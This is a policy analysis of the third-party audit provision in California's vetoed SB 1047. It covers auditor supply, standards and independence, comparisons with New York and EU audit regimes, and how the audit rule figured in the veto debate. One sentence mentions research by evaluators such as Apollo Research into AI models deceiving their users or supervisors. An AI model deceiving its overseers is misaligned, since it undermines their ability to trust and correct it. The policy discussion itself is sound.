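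The enrolled text of SB 1047 would have made it difficult for the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to define by rule what developers owed the public. Its binding rules could cover only the auditing process, so a court might well have struck down a rule that went further. The Board of Frontier Models would also have had to approve the rule. If the state had sued over a violation that an audit found, the judge would have decided what reasonable care required and could have disagreed with the auditor. The company would have faced no civil penalty unless the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

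Still, GovOps could have put pressure on developers without winning in court. Auditors risked penalties if they deliberately or recklessly broke GovOps's rules, so a cautious auditor would have followed even a doubtful one. A company facing an embarrassing public finding might have lowered its limit to 5 to avoid the argument. Anthropic was therefore right that the audits could have given GovOps's advice more force than the word "guidance" implies, although that pressure would have been much weaker than the penalties Anthropic had opposed in July.

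Calvin's overview of the amendments, which predates the August letter, gives the defenders' answer to much of this. He wrote that the limit on civil penalties was meant to prevent premature enforcement, and that GovOps had taken over only the Division's three most important responsibilities. He presented the binding rules as a way to protect the integrity and independence of audits. Developers would choose and presumably pay their own auditors, so non-binding rules would have done little to stop them from hiring lenient ones.

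Anthropic also saw potential in the audits. In its August letter, it said that good implementation could produce well-defined standards for auditors and a "well-functioning audit ecosystem". It listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable, and complained that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety plans. Some of the bill's provisions worried Anthropic, but it expected their burdens to be manageable if the executive branch was judicious.

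It warned that poor implementation could draw audits away from the bill's core safety aims. If GovOps's rules had favoured findings that were easy to prove, such as a late incident report, auditors might have spent most of their time on deadlines and forms and little on whether the invented company's 10-point limit was safe.

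## Were there qualified auditors to do the work?

In 2024, there were enough skilled people for the few audits that SB 1047 would have required at first, but they worked in different kinds of firms, none of which could have done the whole job alone. Doubts about the supply of auditors combine three claims: too few firms were competent, auditors had no agreed standards to audit against, and they could not have stayed independent of a handful of rich clients. Each claim needs a different answer. Money and training can produce more auditors, but only research can produce a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is. Even a large, well-trained profession can be too eager to please the companies that pay it.

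### What the bill's opponents wrote in 2024

Opponents wrote far more about standards than about auditors. *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* (Lacourt, 2024) quotes a June letter from Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, telling lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a similar complaint from his five-page letter to Wiener, about "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". In these passages Sherman objected to the bill's requirements for developers, not to the auditors.

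Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the argument in more detail in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". For example, she said, no standardised evaluation yet allowed a developer to confirm with confidence that a system could cause critical harm. She also complained that the bill relied on guidance that "does not yet exist".

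Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated the point in a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August, attaching a committee staff memo on the latest amendments. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They did not mention auditors in either letter.

On 30 August, SIIA and CTA (2024), trade associations for software and consumer technology companies, asked Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that it wrongly assumed "that standards exist to measure the risk" of misuse and error in frontier models.

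The business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce did not mention audits in its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on 23 August, or in its veto request of 6 September (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024), which the industry group TechNet also signed. Both documents listed what the coalition considered the bill's core problems, including its liability rules, shutdown requirement, checks on cloud customers and vague wording. The Chamber's earlier objections, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted them in June, concerned the limited duty exemption and the shutdown requirement.

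The Chamber also took a different view of standards. It cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute's July draft guidance as proof that the federal government was acting, and told Newsom that California could build on "the safety standards that were just released". Meta and the Chamber could both have been partly right, because the drafts advised developers on managing the risk of misuse but did not supply a test that would produce the same result in two laboratories.

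In 2025, industry groups openly claimed in letters about other bills that there were too few auditors. The Business Software Alliance called the existing AI auditing ecosystem "immature" in a letter reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It said the ecosystem lacked standards for conducting audits, rules for auditors' professional conduct, and sufficient resources. In opposing AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors, the Chamber, TechNet and two other groups called the ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Anthropic came closest to this claim in 2024, when it wrote that implementing SB 1047 well might produce a working audit ecosystem.

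Supporters of SB 1047 paid more attention to independence than its opponents did. Calvin listed binding rules on auditors' integrity and independence among the August improvements. Lofgren and Eshoo had a related fear that the few large firms covered by the bill could "influence regulatory processes to protect their power". They meant the state's regulators, but a company able to influence a regulator could more easily influence an auditor it had chosen and paid.

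### Five clients at most

The claim that there were too few qualified auditors depends on how many audits the bill would have required. Based on the estimates of training compute described earlier, it would probably have required three in 2026, and five a year once Google and Meta had trained large enough models.

Suppose all five needed an audit in the same year, and each audit occupied ten people for four months. That would take 200 person-months, or about 17 people working all year. If the audits needed three times as much work, they would occupy about 50 people. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the first audits would have needed only a few good teams.

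The industry groups' complaints in 2025 were about a much larger task. The Business Software Alliance was worried about AB 1018, which would have required audits of automated systems that help make important decisions about people in both the private sector and government. A shortage of auditors is a serious objection to such a bill, because it covers many companies with many different products, but a weaker objection to SB 1047.

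The skills SB 1047 required were rare. An auditor would have needed help from people who understood biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and the testing of large AI models. AI companies were hiring the same people, usually at salaries an auditing firm would have struggled to match. The bill also set no date for the yearly audit, so several developers might have left it until December and needed the same specialists at once.

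### Who could have audited a developer

Three kinds of organisation already did part of the work in 2024.

| Organisation | What it could have checked | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Large accounting firms** | Records, deadlines and internal controls, using an established method | Staff who could judge tests of dangerous capabilities, and often freedom from other business with AI companies |
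| **Security assessors** | Protection of model weights, access logs and shutdown drills | Knowledge of biological risks and of how to test AI models |
| **Model evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research** | Whether tests were sound, complete and repeatable | Enough staff, experience of compliance audits, and professional rules on independence |

Accounting firms regularly report on matters other than accounts. For example, many software companies pay an accountant to examine their security controls, then share the report with customers. The same method would have suited the parts of SB 1047's audit report on internal controls and compliance with requirements that had set dates. Accountants also answer to licensing boards, which can discipline them for careless work, whereas SB 1047 would have penalised auditors only for deliberate or reckless breaches.

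In *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?*, a July 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski argue that the main difficulty for accounting firms is fitting expertise in frontier models into a method that satisfies both auditing standards and independence rules, rather than hiring technical staff. The Malackowskis run a company that sells AI assurance. Independence was already a problem in May 2024, when PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, agreed to become OpenAI's biggest business customer and the first reseller of the business version of ChatGPT. That deal would have made PwC a poor choice to audit OpenAI.

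Security assessors test companies' defences and certify them against standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management. They could have checked whether a developer had protected its model weights, searched the logs for unreported incidents and watched a shutdown drill. They had no particular skill in judging whether a test involving biological viruses was realistic.

METR and Apollo Research are research organisations that evaluate AI models. METR focuses on what models can do autonomously, and Apollo on whether they deceive the people who use or supervise them. By the end of 2024, METR (under an earlier name) had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, and Apollo had done the same with OpenAI's o1. But these evaluations depended on the access that developers chose to give. Both organisations were small, and neither had a record of checking years of company files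 against a statute.

SB 1047 did not prevent an auditor from combining these skills. In the invented example, an accounting firm could have led the audit, hired a security firm to watch a shutdown drill and asked model evaluators to examine the power-grid test. A biologist could have reviewed the 10-point limit, and the lead auditor would have signed the report. Financial auditors similarly sometimes rely on actuaries to value a company's pension obligations.

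Such a team would probably have caught the late incident report and the incomplete test record. But the lead auditor would have signed off on technical judgments that they could not check. Financial auditors have professional rules for relying on specialists, and they can compare an actuary's method with common practice in the field. In 2024 there was little common practice in testing models for catastrophic risks.

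### The standards that were missing

Auditors need standards for their own conduct and criteria for judging the company. Accountants and government auditors had long had standards of conduct. Meta, Lofgren and the trade associations complained that the criteria were missing because there was no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

This complaint applies mainly to the bill's safety duties. Without the audit rule, a developer would still have had the same difficulty deciding whether its model posed an unreasonable risk. But audits would have made the difficulty more visible. One auditor might have accepted the invented company's 10-point limit while another might have reported it as careless, and no standard would have settled the question.

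In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that advises the president on technology policy, called independent audits central to holding AI companies accountable. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a passage from its report in which the agency wrote that audits were spreading at the same time as technical standards, and that auditors without agreed standards should "show their work" so that others could evaluate them. The agency also recommended that the government work with others on auditor certification and audit methods.

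Having auditors explain how they reached their conclusions is a good approach for the early years of an audit regime. Readers can then compare two auditors who disagree, and the comparison can help build a standard. But SB 1047 did not require auditors to describe their methods.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts on frontier models. Public comments on its draft report show that the problem remained in March 2025. Commenters pointed to an immature field of outside evaluation, a lack of evaluation standards and measurement science, and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. More auditors would have solved only the first of these problems.

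Lawmakers can also avoid part of the problem by narrowing what the auditor judges. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have had auditors check whether a developer followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions. An auditor could do that without an agreed measure of risk. However, a company could pass with a weak protocol as long as it was clear and the company followed it. SB 1047 also required the protocol to meet the standard of reasonable care.

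### Independence from a few rich clients

Having only a few clients would have made the work manageable, but it would also have made auditors more dependent on each one. If a specialist firm audited three of the five developers for equal fees and one left after a critical report, the firm would lose a third of its income from this work, and only two other companies in the market could replace that client. A large accounting firm could easily absorb the lost audit fee but might worry about losing consulting contracts worth much more.

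The working group's final report, published in June 2025, distinguishes evaluations by contractors, which it calls second-party, from true third-party evaluations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes the report as saying that third-party evaluations benefit from "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". Under SB 1047 the developer would have chosen the auditor, signed a contract with it and presumably paid it, so by the working group's definition the bill's "third-party auditor" was closer to a contractor.

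Lawmakers can reduce auditors' dependence on their clients with specific rules. The July 2025 version of AB 1405 barred auditors from having any financial interest in a client beyond the audit fee. It also barred them from taking a job with a client within 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. SB 1047 left such rules to GovOps.

Strict independence rules can also reduce the number of eligible auditors. Many specialists in testing frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or collaborate with those companies on research. The Malackowskis think such ties would disqualify many evaluation labs under the Illinois law, but the rule they describe concerns shared financial interests, and a research collaboration may not involve any. A government that wants auditors to be both independent and expert may have to accept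 fewer of them for several years.

Changing who pays would deal with the problem more directly. A June 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic recommended government money or a pooled fund so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. If each of five developers paid $2 million into a fund, a public body could assign auditors and pay them from it. A developer that disliked a report could not take its fee elsewhere. SB 1047 included no such arrangement, and GovOps would probably have needed new legislation to set up a fund.

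### Does a mandate create its own market?

Supporters of audit mandates answer the shortage claim by arguing that auditors appear when the law creates demand for them. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wrote in support of AB 1405 that new markets cause people "to pivot to fill the void", and added that a public register would be a sensible way for the state to encourage this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly argued in its analysis of SB 53 that government should help useful markets grow where ordinary economic forces don't support them. On this view, waiting for a mature profession before requiring audits could mean waiting indefinitely, because few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy.

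The Malackowskis find support in American history. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 later made independent auditors a regular part of financial markets. In their account, someone first finds a way to measure a new technology, then a profession forms around the measurement, and the market trusts the technology only after that.

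That history only partly supports the mandate argument. Accountants were already an organised profession in 1933, and New York had been certifying them since 1896, so federal law expanded a profession that already had a method. The Malackowskis' sequence also puts measurement before the profession. A mandate can produce people who call themselves auditors without producing a good test for them to use, as two recent laws show.

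### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to help choose people for jobs or promotions to have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. Specialist firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI soon offered these audits, as did consultancies that already analysed hiring data. The number of auditors is uncertain because the city does not register or license them.

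The city kept the audits narrow, which made it easy to find people who could do them. The auditor mainly calculates how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30 of every 100 women and 40 of every 100 men, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city does not ban tools with low ratios.

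Compliance looked poor in *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), for which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Only 18, or about 5 percent, had published an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results chose not to publish. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their tools are not covered.

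Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the system. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had found one case of noncompliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same group.

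New York's experience supports the reply that demand attracts auditors, but it offers little reassurance about the quality of their audits. SB 1047 would have avoided the worst of the compliance problem because its few likely targets were famous companies, and journalists would have noticed a missing report. In New York, nobody knows how many employers use a covered tool. SB 1047 would also have guaranteed auditors the unredacted materials they needed. But it did not define "independent", while New York's rules at least excluded auditors who had helped develop the tool or had a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

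### Europe's platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison because it also covers a small number of very rich technology companies. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission designated the first 19 such services in April 2023, and the first audit reports appeared in late November 2024.

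Platforms covered by the EU's Digital Services Act found auditors in time, mostly among large accounting and consulting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, a specialist that also worked under New York's law, audited Wikipedia. The mandate brought established firms into a new field in little more than a year. The platforms had a strong reason to comply, since the European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Under SB 1047, a developer that hired no auditor would probably have faced no civil penalty unless somebody was harmed.

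Article 37 sets several independence rules that SB 1047 lacked:

- An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audit's subject in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- An auditor cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee cannot depend on the result.

These rules let the platform choose and pay its auditor. EY also audits the annual accounts of Google's and Facebook's parent companies, so it has experience with both businesses and earns two sets of fees from each.

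The quality of the first reports is harder to judge than their number. The law requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a duty nearly as open-ended as reasonable care, and auditors often had to rely on the platforms' own interpretations of such terms. A platform could still receive a negative opinion, because under the Commission's rules a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. The Commission adopted those rules in October 2023, during the first audit period, whereas California's auditors could have worked through all of 2026 without any such rules.

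Europe's experience weakens the claim that no auditors would have taken the work if only a few large companies had been required to hire them. It is less informative about frontier AI, because auditing a social network does not require knowing whether a model can help someone make a virus.

### What California and Illinois did next

Lawmakers took the shortage claim seriously after the veto. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require yearly independent audits, but only from 2030, to give the market a "four-year runway". If SB 1047 had been signed in September 2024, its first audit year would have started about 15 months later. The final version of SB 53 had no audit requirement.

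The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several other California bills that had contained audit rules, including bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care. It found that no bill requiring audits of AI systems had become law by July 2026. The committee attributed this to the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit, by what standards and with what accountability, not to lawmakers losing interest in audits.

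Illinois went ahead with an audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires yearly audits from 2028 for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Auditors must disclose their methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest, which SB 1047 did not require. The Malackowskis welcomed the law but complained that it "describes a profession that does not exist", because it requires auditors to be competent and independent but not to hold a licence or certificate. Their company would benefit from a new assurance profession, but their description of the gap is accurate.

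In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills meant to supply part of the missing framework. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, and its July 2025 version also required auditors to publish their operating procedures. SB 813 creates a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, including voluntary advanced standards that specially designated auditors can apply. In the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July, the state had until 1 July 2027 to establish the commission, and failing to meet the commission's standards would not by itself have made a company liable. The Chamber objected that no seven-person commission could have the expertise to judge standards across so many industries. The committee suggested giving the commission more staff or having working groups develop the standards.

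In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill for a similar system, in which a federal centre would license private organisations to audit frontier developers. Developers would have to hire one of them twice a year. The draft would give auditors access to unredacted materials and to staff, while SB 1047 did not expressly give them access to staff.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. The nonprofit works on how to make frontier AI auditing effective and widespread. It contributes to the field's methods but does not conduct audits itself, so it does not directly increase the number of audit firms. Its launch coincided with the paper by Brundage and colleagues on levels of assurance.

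### Which of the three claims has weakened

The claim that too few firms were competent to do the audits has weakened the most. It was never as strong against SB 1047 as against broader bills, because the first audits would have involved only about five clients. Platforms in Europe also found auditors quickly under a comparable mandate. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill, although it required them to find auditors by 2028. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would have given developers only six months after a law's enactment to engage an independent evaluator. It also called for funding and licensing to help new evaluators develop, so the company did not consider the supply adequate for the long term. Nobody has yet completed a compliance audit of a frontier developer under a state law, and the first Illinois audits will test the claim better than predictions can.

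The claim about standards has weakened only in part. Large developers in California now have to publish safety frameworks, so auditors have written commitments to check. Illinois has adopted the same approach, and SB 813 could produce standards for auditors themselves. But Lofgren's example still applies, because no agreed test shows that a model could not cause critical harm, and an auditor applying SB 1047's standard of reasonable care today would still need to rely on judgment. Judging the protocol's adequacy and the remaining risk after release would still be an auditor's two hardest duties, as they would have been in 2026.

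The claim that auditors lack independence has hardly weakened. New rules limit auditors' investments in their clients and their moves between jobs, but the developer still usually chooses and pays the auditor. More auditors could make this worse by making it easier for a developer to find a lenient one. A public register or licence helps only if the state removes auditors who do poor work, which requires someone to check the audits.

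## What part did the audit rule play in the debate over the veto?

The audit rule played almost no visible part in the debate over the veto. Newsom did not mention audits in his veto message, and neither did most of the people who urged him to reject the bill. Only two of the main outside letters discussed the rule. Anthropic sent one to Newsom on 21 August 2024, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent the other to Wiener on 2 August, before the final amendments.

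These letters show only the public side of the debate. According to *AI companies policy advocacy* (2025), an online survey of developers' positions, the companies seem even more hostile to regulation in private than in public. Their lobbyists may have raised audits in meetings that left no record.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his message to the State Senate on 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected most strongly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive ones, it could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

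He also complained that the bill did not consider whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Finally, he wanted regulation to follow the evidence and keep pace with the technology. He wrote that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but did not explain the phrase.

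Newsom accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols, guardrails and enforceable penalties for bad actors. He also rejected the claim that the state had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. He said a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act.

Newsom's veto message does not contain the words "audit", "auditor" or "third party". He summarised developers' duties as putting "certain safeguards and policies in place". He named the Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve the rules for auditors, but overstated its role by writing that it would "oversee the development of these models".

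### Whether his reasons applied to audits

Newsom's objection to the thresholds applied to audits as it did to the bill's other duties for developers. A small company with a dangerous specialised model would not have needed an auditor. Though Newsom did not argue this, audits might even have added to the false sense of security, because readers could have mistaken a report with no violations for proof that a model was safe. Changing the thresholds would have met his objection without changing the audit rule.

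Governor Newsom's objection that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions does not apply well to the audit requirement. The auditor would have examined a developer's precautions against critical harm, so using the developer's model in a recipe app would not have made the yearly audit longer or stricter.

Of the points in Newsom's veto message, his demand for evidence relates most closely to the audit rule. Auditors would have had to judge reasonable care without an agreed measure of a model's danger, and nobody had tried such audits before. On the other hand, published audit reports would have given the state some of the evidence Newsom wanted, and GovOps would have had to issue new audit rules every year, which would have helped the system adapt. His message gives no sign that he either objected to audits or valued them.

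### The investors' objection

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made the most direct attack on the audit rule. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, was replying to a letter that Wiener had sent the firm on 1 July. None of his seven main objections was about audits. He mentioned the audit rule under civil liability, in a list of obligations that he called expensive and burdensome.

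Ramaswamy wrote that the lack of standardised safety metrics would make audits hard for both auditors and the businesses they examined. He argued that audits might be simple for a large company but would be a heavy burden for a startup. He also warned that competitors or criminals could obtain confidential information from the reports through a public records request.

The August amendments largely answered the warning about confidentiality but did not supply the missing metrics.

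The burden on startups depends on whether the bill would have covered them, and the letter's evidence that it would is weak. Ramaswamy noted that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the bill would soon cover many startups. But 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning an existing covered model. The models he listed, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4, were trained from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26. They also came from Google, Meta and OpenAI. His stronger evidence was that some startups had raised well over $100 million for training, though a company could spend that much on several models without any one of them reaching the cost threshold.

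Other investors and startups concentrated on different parts of the bill. Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises startups, organised a letter that more than 130 founders signed. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported on 24 June that the company claimed the bill could hamper open-source AI and "undermine competition". By then the bill contained its strictest audit rule, which would have required developers to obtain a certificate before release, but the founders may have written their letter before the committee added it.

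The National Venture Capital Association warned Wicks on 6 August of "severe unintended consequences" for innovation and the economy (NVCA, 2024). A month later, it signed the California Chamber of Commerce's request for a veto.

### OpenAI, Google and the trade associations

OpenAI (2024) sent its letter to Wiener on 21 August, with copies to Newsom and the Assembly. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of their importance to national security and competitiveness. He added that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. A similar argument could have applied to private auditors, who would have needed the same specialists, but Kwon did not mention them.

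Wiener replied the same day. In the copy of his statement on Longterm Wiki, he said that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, which he described as asking companies to formalise safety evaluations they had already promised. His remark about the provisions was largely fair, because Kwon named the safety and security protocols and the Board but objected to a state being in charge of them. That objection would have applied to any state audit mandate, yet OpenAI supported the Illinois law in 2026.

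Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, Alice Friend, wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration in June. According to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), she argued that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's claim that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Neither account reports any comment from Google on audits. Google registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended", while Meta registered only "Concerns".

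Most large AI companies could also rely on their trade associations. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all lobbying against the bill themselves or members of groups that were. A company may not have agreed with every position its association took.

NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups told Newsom that the bill regulated the development of models when it should have targeted misuse, and that the harms it sought to prevent were "entirely theoretical". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work. Neither letter mentions audits, although NetChoice and its allies complained about burdensome compliance costs in general.

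### The supporters' case

Supporters had good arguments for outside audits but mostly used them to defend other parts of the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told reporters that a company under commercial pressure should not "be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately". A compliance audit addresses almost exactly that problem, but he was explaining his support for transparency and whistleblower protections. Wiener made a similar point in legislative hearings when he said that nobody knew who would run the companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face.

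In September, employees of leading AI companies also asked Newsom to sign the bill, in a letter covered by Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. They argued that companies could feasibly test powerful models for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards, but they did not ask for outside auditors.

Of the three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave audits the most attention. Calvin, its policy counsel, defended the binding audit rules in his overview of the August amendments, a technical document for people already following the bill. Wiener presented SB 1047 to a wider audience as modest, calling it a "light touch, commonsense measure" in his office's press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

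The leading companies had promised the White House that outsiders would test the security of their models, but had not promised a yearly audit of their compliance. The audit rule was therefore one of the clearest ways in which the bill went beyond existing commitments. Emphasising it would have made it harder for supporters to describe the bill as holding companies to what they had already promised. This may explain why supporters said little about the rule, though none of them gave that as a reason.

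### The main letters and statements compared

| Author and position | Audits mentioned? | What the author said |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, cautiously favourable by August | Yes, on 21 August, but not in its July letter | Audits could help to build a working audit profession, but could also preserve some pre-harm enforcement |
| **Andreessen Horowitz**, opposed | Yes | Auditors lacked standard metrics, startups would struggle with the burden, and confidential information could leak |
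| **OpenAI**, opposed | No | The federal government should regulate frontier models |
| **Wiener**, in answer to OpenAI | No | OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill |
| **Google**, opposed unless amended | Not in the passages quoted by the press | The bill would harm innovation and do little about known risks |
| **Y Combinator and startup founders**, opposed | Not in the passages quoted by the press | Vague wording could "kill California tech" |
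| **California Chamber of Commerce** and allies, including NVCA, opposed | No | Developers would be liable for what others did with their models |
| **NetChoice** and allies, opposed | No | The state should punish misuse, not regulate development |
| **U.S. Chamber of Commerce**, opposed | No | The bill would deter the use of open-source models |
| **SIIA and CTA**, opposed | No | No standards existed to measure the risks |
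| **Members of Congress**, opposed | Not in the letters from Lofgren and Eshoo | Safety evaluations were underdeveloped |
| **AI company employees**, in favour | No | Companies could feasibly test for severe harms |
| **The three sponsors**, in favour | Yes, in Calvin's overview, but not in their statements on the veto | Binding rules would protect auditors' integrity and independence |

Accounts of Anthropic's final position differ. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a retrospective from the supporters' side, counts the company as a late supporter, while *AI companies policy advocacy* lists it as neutral. Anthropic's letter to Newsom cautiously favoured the bill, a position between the two.

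### The committee analysis, the press and the polls

The California Assembly privacy committee's June 2024 analysis gave legislators notice of the audit rule. Its synopsis listed "requiring third party audits beginning in 2028" among the committee's five main amendments, along with the end of the limited duty exemption and changes to the Frontier Model Division.

Press coverage of the audits was brief and sometimes inaccurate. In July, Fortune (2024) wrote that developers would have to comply with "annual model audits", a phrase that suggests model evaluations rather than compliance audits. On 12 August, The Markup wrote that the Frontier Model Division would set up an accreditation process for AI auditors, but the legislature had removed that process on 3 July. The article did not mention the yearly audit. Lawyers advising companies gave fuller accounts, including a commentary in The Recorder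 and a summary from Pillsbury.

In a press release after the veto, Wiener's office claimed that polls had repeatedly shown "overwhelming, bipartisan support" for SB 1047. It gave no figures, sample sizes or question wording, so readers cannot tell from the claim what voters thought of audits. The release also cited a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, and 73 percent had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups obtaining AI. A researcher could hold both views and still oppose mandatory audits.

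### Why other provisions drew more attention

Liability could have cost developers more than audits would have. At $50,000 per person per month, an audit by ten people over four months would have cost $2 million, less than 2 percent of the computing cost of a newly trained covered model. If a violation had caused harm, the civil penalty alone could have exceeded $10 million, and victims might also have sued. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told The Markup that the bill met opposition because "liability is alien to tech".

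Liability was also easier than the audit rule to explain to people outside the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to imagine holding an engine's designer responsible for every dangerous product someone else might build with it. The comparison exaggerated a developer's responsibility under the bill, which required reasonable care and did not cover every harm, but there was no equally simple comparison for an auditor's report.

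The audit rule would have applied to only a handful of rich developers, so few outsiders had a direct reason to write to the governor about it. Concern about open models gave companies that were not regulated by the bill a reason to oppose it. Startups and universities build on models that larger companies release, and they feared that Meta and others would stop publishing model weights.

In its veto request, the Chamber criticized the bill's computing threshold, calling the bill "overly broad and too narrow". It argued that size was a poor measure of risk and that cheaper models could cause the same harms. Newsom's main argument for the veto, three weeks later, was very similar. Other critics had already made the same point, so the similarity does not prove that the Chamber persuaded him.

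The argument for federal regulation also gave companies a reason to reject the whole bill without discussing its details, as OpenAI did. By September, objections to the whole bill were the only ones that mattered much, because the legislature could no longer amend it and Newsom had to accept or reject all of it. An opponent who disliked only the audit clause would have had a better chance of changing it in July or August.

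In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that developers and their trade associations predicted that regulating how companies build models, instead of the harms people cause with them, would hamper innovation. Their objection covered the audit of development practices, but it would have been just as strong without the audit.

By the time of the veto debate, the audit rule could no longer stop a release, so companies had less reason to fight it than they would have had in June.

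### Wiener's response and the working group

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of "massive corporations" and said that companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable. He accused Newsom of arguing both that the bill went too far and that it did not go far enough, and he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He added that Newsom's office had not offered these criticisms while there was still time to change the text.

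The sponsors' statements in the same press release were equally general. Calvin called the veto a gamble with public safety, and Gandhi warned of attacks on the financial system and the power grid. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action came closest to arguing for audits when she said that voters "don't trust companies to prioritize safety on their own". None of them mentioned the audit rule.

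Newsom's expert working group recommended third-party assessments in its June 2025 report. These are a broader category than SB 1047's compliance audits because they can include testing the models themselves. The California Assembly privacy committee cited that recommendation when it added yearly audits to SB 53, but the final bill left them out. In *What They Are Saying*, Wiener's office still presented the final bill as enacting the group's recommendations, and listed published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections.
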